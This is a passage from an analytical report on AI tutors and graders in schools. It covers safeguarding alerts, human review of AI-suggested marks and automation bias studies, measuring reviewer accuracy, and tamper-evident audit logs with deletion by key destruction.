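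Vendors and districts reply that some alerts prevent serious harm. Lawrence officials say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A school counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told Bryan and Lurye about receiving three or four alerts a month. The counsellor said the district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases, and that families often had not known there was a problem. Lightspeed, which sells a similar product, says it helps understaffed schools notice early signs of abuse and self-harm. Many parents would accept 800 unnecessary checks if even a few of the Lawrence alerts saved a life.

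Nobody can say how many of those pupils would have found help anyway, and Bryan and Lurye report that no independent research shows that such software measurably reduces suicide or violence. They cite a 2023 study by RAND, a US research organisation, which found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. The counsellor in Vancouver also said students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND study, said that issuing more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors.

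### Who receives the alert

Tutoring products differ in whom they alert. When Khanmigo's moderation system detects a problem, it emails an adult connected to the child's account with details of the exchange, according to Khan Academy's *What safety features does Khanmigo have?*. Kira Learning, which makes a teaching platform with a chat assistant, notifies the class's teacher of record if a student writes about being hurt or intending to hurt themselves or someone else, and includes the student's name and words. Kira Learning's *AI Companion* reminds US teachers that many states legally require them to report suspected abuse and, in some cases, suicidal thoughts.

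Alerting a parent is sensible when a child mentions self-harm, but it could be dangerous when the child has written that the parent hits them. An adult connected to a Khanmigo account might be that parent, and Khan Academy mentions no exception for such cases. Alerting a teacher is safer in this situation, though a mathematics teacher may have little training in what to do next.

Under England's standards, the Department for Education expects products to send high-risk alerts "within an agreed timescale" to each school's designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. A product should require the lead's contact details during set-up and confirm them before it goes live, so that alerts go to a specific person. It should also alert local supervisors, meaning staff at the school or college, when a learner tries to reach harmful content or discloses something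 that suggests a safeguarding problem. The standards do not include a timescale or cover arrangements for when the lead is away.

They also cover what the pupil sees. A product that detects distress should always direct the learner to human help, such as a teacher, a relative, a friend or a crisis service, and should never suggest keeping the problem secret. For milder signs, it can point to suitable support pages. For more serious signs, it should also alert the safeguarding lead. Developers should publish their protocol for mental health crises.

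Rori's high-risk message would fall short of this. The chatbot told the student that someone might get in touch, then stopped replying without naming anyone to contact in the meantime. Levonian and Henkel argue that ending the chat was more ethical than letting a language model improvise a response to a serious disclosure, and I find that persuasive for a model of that period. But they accept that their approach was not ideal, and suggest connecting the student to a person in the same chat or to contacts at their school. Even a fixed message with a local helpline number would have been better than not replying.

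Fewer descriptions come from universities. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI examiner that questions students in writing about their own programs. If a student writes that they are panicking, crying or unable to continue, the examiner ends the exam without computing a grade, and a teaching assistant receives the message and a link to the transcript. Staff can then arrange a new session, so a false alarm does little harm and the examiner can reasonably act on a single message. But it relies only on what the student types, so it will not respond to someone who freezes and types nothing.

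### Nights, holidays and slow alerts

Pupils use these tools when schools are closed. EdSurge's *With Teens Comfortable Confiding in AI, Should Schools Embrace It* (2026) describes Brittani Phillips, a counsellor in Putnam County, Florida, who received a "severe" alert about an eighth grader at around 7 p.m. from Alongside, an emotional-support chatbot rather than a tutor. She spent the evening on the phone with the boy's mother and also called the police. A year later, he was well.

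The chain worked as it should here because one counsellor, who had about 360 pupils to support, looked at her phone that evening and knew what to do. A school that relies on one person needs a second contact for when she is on a plane or asleep. Gaggle has this kind of backup. If the danger seems imminent, its staff phone the school, and in rare cases where nobody answers they may ask the police to check on the pupil. This means someone can respond when the school can't be reached, but it also means sending officers to a child's home based on a screenshot.

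*Relic and Gumi* (2026), a paper on the design of an AI companion, lists what a crisis protocol would have to settle before a larger trial with real users, including triggers, wording, staffing and response times. If the alert cannot get through, the system should give a fallback reply that people have approved in advance and record the failure for review. The paper also warns against implying that someone is monitoring continuously. That seems especially important for a tutor, because a pupil who believes a teacher is reading along may wait for help instead of asking for it.

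Alerts can also fail for technical reasons. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with a study mode, and promised to warn parents with linked accounts about dangerous conversations, ideally within an hour. Education Week's *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies young people and technology. Its testers posed as teenagers and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders for up to an hour, but the parent accounts received no warning.

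OpenAI disputes the method. It told Common Sense that parents receive notifications only once the two accounts have been linked for three hours, according to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026). Common Sense replied that this explained the results for some of its test accounts but not all. Four alerts did arrive during its broader testing, from accounts with longer conversation histories, so the system worked at least some of the time. But a family that links its accounts because of an immediate worry could go three hours without notifications. The testers also found that the chatbot failed to offer crisis resources in more than a quarter of the cases that warranted them, which the linking delay would not explain.

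A school can check much of this before pupils start using a product. Staff could send test disclosures from a pupil account on a weekday morning and a Sunday night, including one in slang and one in a second language that pupils speak at home, and time how long a person takes to respond. Confirming the safeguarding lead's email address, a check included in the English standards, shows where alerts will go but not how quickly anyone will respond.

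## Human sign-off on grades, and how reliably reviewers catch errors

Most messages between an AI tutor and pupils don't need human review, but a person must take responsibility for every grade. Usually, a teacher or trainer signs off by reviewing the AI's suggested mark and accepting or changing it. This protects learners only if the reviewer notices when the suggestion is wrong.

### From suggested mark to final grade

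Suppose an AI assistant marks a first-year student's essay against a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. It suggests 58 out of 100 and gives a reason under each criterion, such as that the essay cites evidence but never weighs it. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Experimental Physics Laboratory Reports* (2026) advises teachers to use such output to decide where to look closely, not as the grade. It adds that AI may help more with some criteria than with others.

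The software can also flag uncertain marks for a closer look, for example by having the model mark the same essay several times. If the scores are 57, 58 and 58, the lecturer can probably read the essay quickly, but if they are 49, 58 and 66, a person should mark it from scratch.

This method fails when the model is consistently wrong, because a model that gives an excellent essay 64 every time will look certain. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* describes a study in which two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 undergraduate bioscience essays. They tended to mark weak essays too high and strong ones too low, and one AI mark differed from the human mark by 40 points out of 100.

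Marks near a grade boundary also deserve human review. The University of Cambridge (2026) reports that, on 761 psychology essays from three UK universities, three leading models matched the degree class awarded by human examiners only 35–65% of the time and were least accurate at the boundaries between classes. But a rule that sends reviewers every essay the AI scores between 68 and 72 would miss many of these cases. If the model pulls marks towards the middle, an essay worth 72 may be scored 64, far below the boundary at 70.

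A second marker can catch some of these errors by re-marking a random sample, provided they don't see the earlier marks or comments. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) took this precaution with an AI marker, erasing the human scores and comments from the scripts and, in a later round, also withholding the AI's own earlier scores.

The lecturer then decides the final mark, and the student can appeal. Appeals mostly reveal marks that were too low, since a student who received 58 has a reason to complain if they deserved 68 but not if they deserved 48.

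Placements and training certificates can follow the same steps, but mistakes in them are harder to correct. A pupil wrongly placed in a lower mathematics group gets easier work, and so has fewer chances to show that the placement was wrong. A trainee forklift driver who passes a safety test by mistake won't appeal, so the error may go unnoticed until the trainee is working alongside colleagues in a warehouse.

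### Measuring agreement with weighted kappa

Second marking gives two marks for each piece of work, and the institution needs a way to compare them. The percentage of identical grades is easy to understand but misleading when most learners get the same grade. Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

In this invented example, a lecturer and an AI have each graded the same 20 essays.

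| Lecturer's grade | AI: fail | AI: pass | AI: distinction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Pass | 1 | 10 | 1 | 12 |
| Distinction | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 13 | 3 | 20 |

They agree on 15 essays, or 75%. The common version of weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two grades, so a one-grade gap counts as 1 and a two-grade gap counts as 4. All five disagreements here are one grade apart, so their weights add up to 5.

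The next step is to work out what the cost would be if the AI gave out its 4 fails, 13 passes and 3 distinctions at random. On average, for example, 4 × 3 / 20 = 0.6 of the failing essays would receive a distinction, at a cost of 4 each. Adding up all the possible disagreements gives 15. Then:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed cost / cost expected by chance) = 1 − 5/15 = 0.67

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the AI changed its grade for one of the distinction essays from a pass to a fail, the two markers would still agree on 75% of essays, but kappa would drop to 0.50. An AI that gave all 20 essays a pass would agree with the lecturer on 60% of them but have a kappa of 0.

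Kappa does not show which way the AI errs. *Operating characteristics of agreement metrics in AI-based scoring* uses separate indicators to show this, including the average difference between AI and human marks and the slope of a line relating the two. If the lecturer marks one essay ten points higher than another and the AI marks it only five points higher, the AI is marking too close to the middle.

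Human markers also disagree with one another. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), a study of nearly 800 calculus students, notes considerable disagreement among human graders, especially on borderline or unconventional answers. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that a language model and teaching assistants often disagreed about how to grade mathematical proofs. A kappa of 0.67 between an AI and a lecturer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how closely two lecturers would agree. It may also not hold at another university, since agreement is specific to the model, prompt and institution, according to *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026).

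The calculation also assumes that the lecturer marked without seeing the AI's suggestion. If they saw the AI's mark of 58 and settled on 60, kappa could be high even though both marks are wrong.

### What the rules expect of a reviewer

The EU AI Act lists evaluating learning outcomes as a high-risk use of AI in education, which covers AI-suggested grades and marks in vocational courses that lead to a certificate. Many placement decisions are also on the list, under admission or the assessment of a person's level.

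Article 14 of the Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the institution to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

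Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A university could train its lecturers on automation bias and let them change any mark without ever finding out whether they change marks when they should.

According to the Act's introductory text, a system that checks a teacher's finished marks against that teacher's usual pattern and points out anomalies can fall outside the high-risk class. The teacher decides on each mark before the AI checks it.

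In the United States, the National Academy for AI Instruction says it will teach educators not to use AI for "automated grading without human review" or for automated placement decisions, including course selection, ability grouping and special education referrals. This rule covers how the academy trains teachers and does not require Microsoft to block such uses in its products. The agreement also does not define review, so a teacher who accepts thirty suggested marks in a minute could claim to have reviewed them.

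### What teachers do with a wrong suggestion

The most direct test of sign-off is a study from Greece, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). The researchers showed 1,339 teachers a piece of student work in their own subject with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong, because some teachers saw work that deserved an 8 and the others saw work that deserved a 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and half that an AI had. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the right mark before entering their own.

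| | Deserved mark | Suggested mark | Average error in the teacher's mark: "colleague" | Average error in the teacher's mark: "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh suggestion | 8 | 5 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Generous suggestion | 2 | 5 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The suggestions were wrong by three points, and the teachers' own marks were still wrong by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average. If most of those marks erred in the direction of the suggestion, about half of the original error remained, even with the checklist. It is unclear how much of this the suggestions caused, because no group marked the work without a suggestion.

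Goulas and colleagues focus on the difference between the two labels. When the suggestion was harsh, teachers' marks were further off if they believed the suggestion came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers put the gap at 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is the basis for their figure of a 22% larger error. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the suggestion was generous, the label made no statistically significant difference.

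A loss of 0.2 or 0.3 points out of ten is small for one exercise, though it could add up if an AI suggested harsh grades for the same student all year. The error that remained under either label seems more worrying. It was larger for generous suggestions than for harsh ones, a pattern the paper discusses less. The comparison is rough because the student's answers differed between the two scenarios, and some teachers may give a weak student a few points for effort regardless of the suggested grade.

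Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes an AI seem competent, which would explain why teachers defer more to a harsh AI than to a harsh colleague. This explanation doesn't fit well with their own data, in which teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both scenarios. The researchers also asked for these ratings after the teachers had entered a mark, so a teacher might have adjusted their opinion of the AI to fit the mark they had just given.

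Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that distrust had not made teachers more vigilant. The difference between the labels was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. A school's keenest AI users may not be the best people to check AI marks.

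The experiment leaves out much of ordinary marking. Each teacher judged one exercise in an online survey, no real student was affected, and the incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity. In real work, teachers have no checklist, usually mark many pieces together, and often do so late in the day. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity and time pressure might lead teachers to rely more on the AI or more on their own judgement.

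### Warnings that change the mark

AI can influence a grade without suggesting one. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) asked 214 university teachers to mark the same Chinese course paper on online education. Each teacher first saw a fictitious report estimating that an AI had written either 7% or 87% of the paper. Half of the reports also highlighted four conventional sentences in red.

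The same paper received an average mark of 73.3 out of 100 with the 7% report and no highlighting, 60.6 with the 87% report, and 51.6 when the 87% report also highlighted the sentences. Ratings of its logical structure also fell, from 4.5 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale, although the soundness of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.

Some teachers may have deliberately lowered the mark to penalize suspected cheating. That could explain lower scores for originality, and perhaps for the paper as a whole, but it is a less convincing explanation for lower scores on structure. The estimates of 7% and 87% were also extremely far apart, and only 16 of the teachers had ever used a detection tool. Experienced users might react less strongly to a report with a middling estimate.

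Highlighting sentences in red made a high estimate more persuasive, but it made no significant difference to the mark with the 7% report. This matters for the design of sign-off because many people expect explanations to help a reviewer judge a suggestion. A teacher who already suspects the student may read an ordinary phrase as proof, and an AI's written reasons for a suggested mark could have the same effect.

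### Harsh and generous errors

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial of FeedbackWriter, a tool for giving feedback on student writing, in a large undergraduate course. The tool tags each rubric item as satisfied or missing and drafts a comment. Teaching assistants had different experiences with harsh and generous errors. Those who used the tool spent about as long on grading as those without it, and wrote fuller and better feedback.

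Reviewers easily corrected the AI when it wrongly tagged an item as missing, but found it harder to notice when it wrongly tagged one as satisfied. A likely reason is that reviewers look for an item tagged "missing", and finding it settles the question, but they have no reason to look when the tag is "satisfied".

The paper concludes that the AI can be strict because assistants can easily correct it. The Greek results are a reason for caution, since teachers who were shown the facts still raised the harsh mark only part of the way. An assistant can disprove the claim that an essay has no counterargument by pointing to one, but a low overall mark contains no specific claim to disprove. Strict tagging may therefore be safer for individual rubric items than for whole grades.

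An assistant reviewing grades is less likely to notice errors in a student's favor, and the student is unlikely to appeal them. An institution therefore can't rely on sign-off or appeals to find these errors and has to look for them deliberately.

Teachers are often confident that they remain in charge. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), a small pilot with volunteers in Puget Sound schools in Washington State, teachers valued the AI's written feedback, questioned its scores and did not treat its output as final. This is encouraging, but the Greek teachers were also sceptical of AI grading.

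### Would scoring first help?

One remedy is for the teacher to choose a mark before seeing the AI's. None of these studies tested this, and no other published experiment on grading seems to have done so. It should help because the AI's mark can't influence the teacher's initial choice, though the teacher might still move towards it afterwards. It would also remove much of the time saved by using AI, since the teacher would have to read everything properly.

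Two registered experiments would at least show how much an AI suggestion changes a mark. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, which was due to run from September to November 2025, compares teachers who see no AI input, a suggested grade, or a suggested grade with a short explanation. The explanation group is particularly useful given the earlier result with the red sentences. *Teacher Biases and AI* compares markers who have no AI, an untrained chatbot, or an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh. Neither design includes a group that scores the work before seeing any AI input.

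Most workplace evidence on automation bias comes from people doing their jobs, not from assessors signing off trainees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes users of older automated systems, in aviation for example, who overlooked problems the system had not flagged and acted on incorrect advice. It also cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. An assessor confirming an AI-marked safety test does similar work, so the risk probably carries over, but these studies can't be used to estimate how many unqualified trainees would pass.

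### The five errors in the LearnLM trial

In experiments, researchers know the right answers, so they can measure how many errors people miss. In everyday use nobody has those answers, so a high acceptance rate could mean that the AI's work is good or that reviewers are missing its errors. The LearnLM trial, in which tutors approved or changed every draft before a pupil saw it, illustrates this problem.

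*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%. That total includes every draft, but the search for errors seems to have covered only the 926 that tutors changed. According to the methods section, the team counted the drafts that tutors had approved unchanged, then classified the revisions by comparing each original with the tutor's version. According to the appendix, this classification covered every modified draft, and tutors flagged factual errors as they did it. All five listed errors have a tutor's correction beside them.

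The paper's discussion describes the review more broadly, as a review of "the drafted messages", so someone may also have read the approved drafts, but the paper does not describe such a step. If nobody did, any errors in the 2,691 approved drafts went uncounted and reached pupils.

If the tutors caught a share *c* of all errors, the best estimate of the total, including uncounted errors, is 5/*c*.

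| Share of errors that tutors caught | Estimated errors in all drafts | Estimated errors sent to pupils |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 6 | about 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 20% | 25 | 20 |
| 10% | 50 | 45 |

The trial did not measure *c*, and five errors are too few to estimate the total precisely. Even if tutors had exactly a 50% chance of catching each error, finding five would be reasonably compatible with any total from 5 to about 19 errors.

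The 0.1% figure is better understood as the rate of errors that tutors noticed. LearnLM still doesn't look unreliable, because even twenty-five errors would be only 0.7% of its drafts, a rate many schools would accept.

The five errors give some idea of what a tutor could miss. One draft contained a stray Chinese word, which was easy to spot. The paper classes three others as hallucinations, in which the model invented or misreported a detail. In one, LearnLM told a pupil "you're saying" that an event was certain, and the tutor changed this to "impossible". In another, it asked about three numbers, and the tutor changed this to two. Such sentences look fine on their own, so a tutor has to compare the draft with the question and with what the pupil wrote to notice the error. A tutor with several chats open may not do that every time.

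### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose one reviewer at each of two schools checks 100 drafts. In the first school, 5 drafts are bad and the reviewer catches all of them. In the second, 25 are bad and the reviewer catches only 5. Both reviewers approve the rest, so both schools report a 95% approval rate, even though 20 bad drafts reach learners in the second school and none do in the first.

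If reviewers change only bad drafts, with *q* as the share of drafts that are bad and *c* as the share of those that the reviewer catches:

approval rate = 1 − *qc*

The approval rate gives only the product of *q* and *c*, so it rises whether a better model lowers *q* or a more careless reviewer lowers *c*. If approvals climb from 75% to 90% over a term, a school cannot tell from this figure whether the AI has improved or the staff have stopped reading.

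The LearnLM tutors changed a quarter of the drafts, so they were evidently reading them. But most of the changes concerned pacing, clarity or tone, and a tutor who notices that a pupil is losing patience may still miss a wrong digit. It is also unclear how reliably FeedbackWriter's reviewers caught errors. Teaching assistants kept almost all of the AI's judgements on some rubric items, perhaps because the AI was nearly always right about them or because nothing prompted the assistants to check.

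*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* suggests displaying the AI's confidence for each item, so that teaching assistants can skim the safer ones. That would be a sensible use of their time if the confidence levels were accurate, but where the AI was confidently wrong, the display would discourage them from checking.

### Testing the reviewer

To find out what reviewers miss, an institution needs cases where it already knows the answer. It can create some by mixing deliberate mistakes, called seeded errors, into the normal work. English exam boards similarly check their human markers with scripts that senior examiners have already marked. The Greek experiment in effect gave each teacher one seeded error.

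If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, although with so few errors the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. If the same reviewer also found seven real errors, the best estimate is that there were ten in total and the reviewer missed three.

If the seeded errors are more obvious than real ones, or if reviewers work out which errors were seeded, the estimate of how many errors reviewers catch will be too high. The seeds should include marks that are too generous as well as too harsh, and misreported details as well as wrong sums. For grades, somebody has to remove every seed before the marks go out. Seeding is harder in live tutoring, because the software would have to intercept any seed the reviewer missed while a pupil waits for an answer.

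In a blind re-review, which needs no invented mistakes, a second person judges a random sample of items that the first reviewer approved, without seeing the AI's mark or the first reviewer's decision. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* used a partial version of this method, in which outside evaluators gave their own scores. But they were assessing the AI's output against the AI's own rubric, and the paper calls their view only "partially decoupled".

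In the LearnLM trial, a second tutor could have read 300 of the 2,691 approved drafts. If they found no errors, the true error rate among approved drafts would probably be below 1%, since statisticians commonly take three divided by the sample size as the upper limit in such cases. That would still allow for up to 27 errors in the full set. Reading all the approved drafts at 20 seconds each would take about 15 hours, which seems manageable for a trial but much less so for a busy school.

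The second reader will miss errors too, but comparing two independent readers' lists gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reader finds eight errors in a batch, the second finds six, and four appear on both lists. The second reader found half of the errors the first reader found, so the second reader's six are probably about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about twelve. Together the readers found ten, so they missed about two. The number missed is likely to be higher than this estimate, because both readers tend to find the same easy errors.

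An institution can also cap how many items one person reviews in an hour, or how many chats they supervise at once. A cap leaves more time for each, but there is little evidence on where to set it. When the LearnLM Team asked tutors to name LearnLM's most useful feature, 82.4% chose support for helping several students at the same time. In an informal test after the trial, tutors kept up with more simultaneous conversations when LearnLM drafted the messages. The test measured how many conversations they could handle, not how many errors they would catch. A school could increase the workload gradually while planting errors for reviewers to find, and stop raising it when they start to catch a smaller share.

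Systems could also require reviewers to give a reason when they approve a mark, whereas many may ask for one only when reviewers change it. This slows approval, which removes one incentive to click through. But if the AI's reasons are on the screen, a tired reviewer can copy them. Asking reviewers where the evidence for each credited point appears in the student's work would probably be more useful. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* asked the same of the AI in its second round. If an item were wrongly tagged as satisfied, the reviewer would look for the evidence and not find it. The idea follows from what the FeedbackWriter assistants struggled with, but it still needs its own trial.

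The choice of reviewer may also matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment on people checking AI suggestions in a labelling task, attitudes towards AI predicted success better than demographic factors did. The experiment did not involve teachers, and a school can hardly select staff by their opinions of AI. But a school could give every reviewer the same short set of planted errors before they start, then show them which ones they missed. Megalokonomou told Dolan that she is developing related training to help teachers recognise when their own judgement is likely to be wrong.

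## What an audit log records and how it is protected

A second reader can re-check approved drafts only if the software has saved them. A school also needs saved records to investigate a parent's complaint. Suppose a mother tells the school that its AI maths tutor taught her son that 1/2 + 1/3 is 2/5. She has no screenshot, and he only vaguely remembers the conversation. The school has to find out what appeared on his screen, where the mistake started and who approved it.

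The interaction log can be used to answer those questions. The access log records who has opened a conversation, including whether a company engineer read it last week or somebody opened it after the complaint arrived. The two logs should be stored separately and managed by different people, because an employee who reads pupils' conversations out of curiosity has a reason to erase the evidence and should not be able to.

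### One reviewed turn, field by field

In this fictional record, a human tutor reviews each draft, as in the LearnLM trial. "Retrieved material" means course content that the software looks up and adds to the prompt.

| Field | Sample entry | What it tells the school | What stays unknown without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session and turn | Session 2291, turn 4 of 9 | Which messages came before and after | Whether the tutor corrected the mistake a minute later |
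| Time | 6 October 2026. Message 10:42:17, draft 10:42:20, reply 10:42:26 | Whether this is the lesson the mother means | Whether the reviewer had time to read the draft |
| Learner | L-7f3a | Whether the conversation is her son's | Whose conversation it was |
| Learner's message | "I added the tops and the bottoms so 2/5?" | What the reply was answering | Whether the tutor confirmed 2/5 or something else |
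| Model and prompt version | Model release 3, prompt 14 | Which setup produced the draft | Which other pupils' conversations need checking |
| Retrieved material | Question 812, version 2, correct answer 5/6 | Whether the model had the right answer in front of it | Whether the mistake began in the course material |
| Draft | "Okay, 2/5 is right. How did you get the 5?" | What the model wrote | Whether the model or the reviewer made the mistake |
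| Filter results | Filter 9, highest score 0.01, no block | Whether the filter ran and what it found | Whether the filter passed the draft or never saw it |
| Reviewer's action | Reviewer R-08, edited | Who let the message through | Who can explain the decision |
| Final text | "Great, 2/5 is right. How did you get the 5?" | What the boy read | Whether the complaint is justified |

The mother was right. The model had the correct answer but still confirmed the wrong one. The filter could not have caught this because it checks for harmful content, not arithmetic errors. The reviewer spent six seconds on the draft, improved its tone and missed the error. If the log held only the final text, the school might conclude that the tutor cannot add fractions. If version 2 of the question had listed 2/5 as the correct answer, every class using it would have had the same problem, and retraining the reviewer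 would not have fixed it.

A complaint about harmful advice makes other fields more important. Suppose a father reports that the assistant told his daughter to skip meals until she had finished revising. A filter score of 0.38 against a threshold of 0.40 would mean that the filter detected something but the threshold was too high. A missing score would suggest a technical fault. The school would also want a record of any alert, including who received it and when, and the earlier messages, since the girl may have already mentioned not eating.

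The software has to save the draft when the model generates it. Running the same prompt again may produce a different draft, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the model's developer may have retired that model by the time anyone complains. A version number such as "prompt 14" is useful only if the product developer can still retrieve the text of that prompt.

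The learner's code, L-7f3a, is a pseudonym. The school holds the list that links it to a name and stores that list separately from the log, so an engineer can study a faulty draft without learning whose it was. This protection is only partial, because children type their own names, their friends' names and the name of their street, and software that removes these will miss some. The records remain personal data for the school under European data protection law because the school can look up the name.

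An entry in the access log is much shorter. The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with AI providers requires a timestamp, a user identifier and the action taken, for example "8 October 2026, 15:12, staff account T-114, opened session 2291". This shows who looked but not why, so it doesn't distinguish a safeguarding check from idle curiosity. A field for the reason would help. England's Department for Education already expects teachers to record a reason when they override a learner's time limit.

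### Append-only storage and the hash chain

Both logs are more convincing if nobody can change them unnoticed. With append-only storage, the software can add records but cannot change or remove them. If reviewer R-08 pressed "approve" by accident, the software adds the correction as a new record, and the mistaken approval stays in the log. But whoever administers the storage may be able to switch off the append-only setting.

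A hash chain makes such tampering visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, its fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 64 characters. The same text gives the same fingerprint every time, a single changed comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. Each new record's fingerprint also takes in the previous fingerprint:

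h(i) = H(h(i − 1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the fingerprint of record number i, and h(0) is an agreed starting value.

A toy version is easy to check by hand. Each record is a number, and H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the record, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. The chain starts from 0. Later, somebody changes record 2 from 45 to 46.

| Record | Original value | Original fingerprint | Altered value | Fingerprint after the change |
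|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 28 | 46 | 29 |
| 3 | 30 | 24 | 30 | 31 |
| 4 | 8 | 75 | 8 | 23 |

Records 3 and 4 are unchanged, but their fingerprints no longer match the stored ones. An investigator who recalculates the chain can find the first mismatch at record 2. The toy function is too weak for real use because a forger could also change record 3 from 30 to 23, which would bring its fingerprint back to 24 and hide the tampering. With SHA-256, finding such a compensating change is not feasible in practice.

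Someone who controls the whole log can cheat more easily by altering record 2 and recalculating every later fingerprint, which leaves a consistent chain. To guard against this, the company can send a copy of the latest fingerprint to someone else. If it emailed record 4's fingerprint, 75, to the school on Tuesday night, the school would notice on Wednesday that the fingerprint had changed to 23. The school can also use the copy to detect that the last few records have been removed, since a shortened chain is otherwise still valid. A fingerprint takes up one line of an email, and the school does not have to store any conversations to use it.

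Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* describes a regulator who, six months after an event, asks a company to prove that nobody has modified its log. Ordinary application logs record events well but do not provide that proof. A school in a dispute with its supplier would be in much the same position as the regulator, probably with less technical help.

### What an intact chain does not prove

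An unbroken chain, checked against an outside copy, shows that nobody has changed the records since the date of that copy, but not that the records were accurate when they were made. A bug could save the draft in the "final text" field, and the chain would preserve the error. A colleague could approve drafts on a reviewer's unlocked screen, and the log would name the wrong person. A record of an approval also does not show that anyone read the draft, although a gap of one second between draft and approval is fairly good evidence that nobody did.

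Missing records are harder to find than false ones. If the logging software crashes for ten minutes, those turns never enter the chain, so there is no broken link. Numbering the turns helps, because a jump from turn 4 to turn 6 shows that a record is missing. It also helps to compare the log with an independent count. If the model developer billed for 10,412 requests in October and the log holds 10,398 drafts, someone should explain the other 14, though some may be harmless retries.

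A school can also test the log, just as an institution tests reviewers with planted errors. Staff could hold a short conversation from a test account, include one message that should trigger a filter, take screenshots, and compare them with the log the next day. This requires no cryptography and catches the most likely faults. For most schools, a complete record without a hash chain would be more useful than a tamper-proof record that leaves out the drafts, because careless logging is probably more common than forgery.

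### Deleting records without breaking the chain

A log that nobody can alter seems incompatible with a family's request to delete a pupil's records. If the company deletes them, the log's chain breaks at each deleted record, and an auditor cannot tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up.

One solution is to encrypt each record before writing it to the log. The software creates a separate random key for each learner and stores it in another system. It encrypts the text of every record with that key and calculates the fingerprint from the encrypted version. When the family asks for deletion, the institution destroys the key. The encrypted text stays in place and every fingerprint still matches, but nobody can read what the learner wrote. The software then adds a record of the deletion, including the date and who authorised it.

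The fingerprint has to come from the encrypted text. Many of a pupil's messages are as short as "yes" or "2/5", so anyone holding a fingerprint of the plain text could compute fingerprints for a few hundred likely answers until one matched.

Destroying the key doesn't affect copies that somebody exported earlier or fields left unencrypted, such as session times. A forgotten backup of the key store would also make the encrypted records readable again. The academy's agreement addresses part of this. Companies may not store keys beside the data they protect, and they must include backups in their deletion processes. They must also rotate keys at least once a year, but re-encrypting old records under a new key would change the encrypted text and break the chain. Engineers usually avoid this by encrypting each learner's key under a master key and replacing only the master key. The agreement doesn't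 specify whether that counts as rotation.

It is also unclear whether destroying a key counts as deletion. Under the agreement, a company must "permanently delete" data from active systems within 180 days of the customer's request, but it may make backup copies "commercially unrecoverable" instead. Destroying the key fits the wording for backups well, but fits the wording for active systems less well. A stricter design avoids this problem by putting only a fingerprint of the encrypted text into the chain, so the company can delete the encrypted text too without breaking the chain.

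A mother who complains about the fractions lesson on Thursday and asks for deletion on Friday may destroy the only evidence for her complaint. Under the agreement, a documented legal hold can postpone deletion, but a complaint to a head teacher may not be a legal matter, so the school should explain this risk before deleting the records.

### What the three sets of rules require

England's standards, the EU AI Act and the academy's agreement all contain logging clauses, but they ask for quite different records.

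| | English standards | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Academy's agreement, Addendum B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the log | Prompts, responses and performance metrics | Events relevant to risks, major changes and monitoring | All access to student and educator data |
| Text of the conversation | Yes | Not expressly | Not in this clause |
| Minimum retention | None | Six months | 180 days |
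| Protection against changes | No rule for logs | No rule in the logging articles | "Standard users" cannot modify the log |
| Access for others | Authorised staff | Authorities, on a reasoned request | The academy can query the log |

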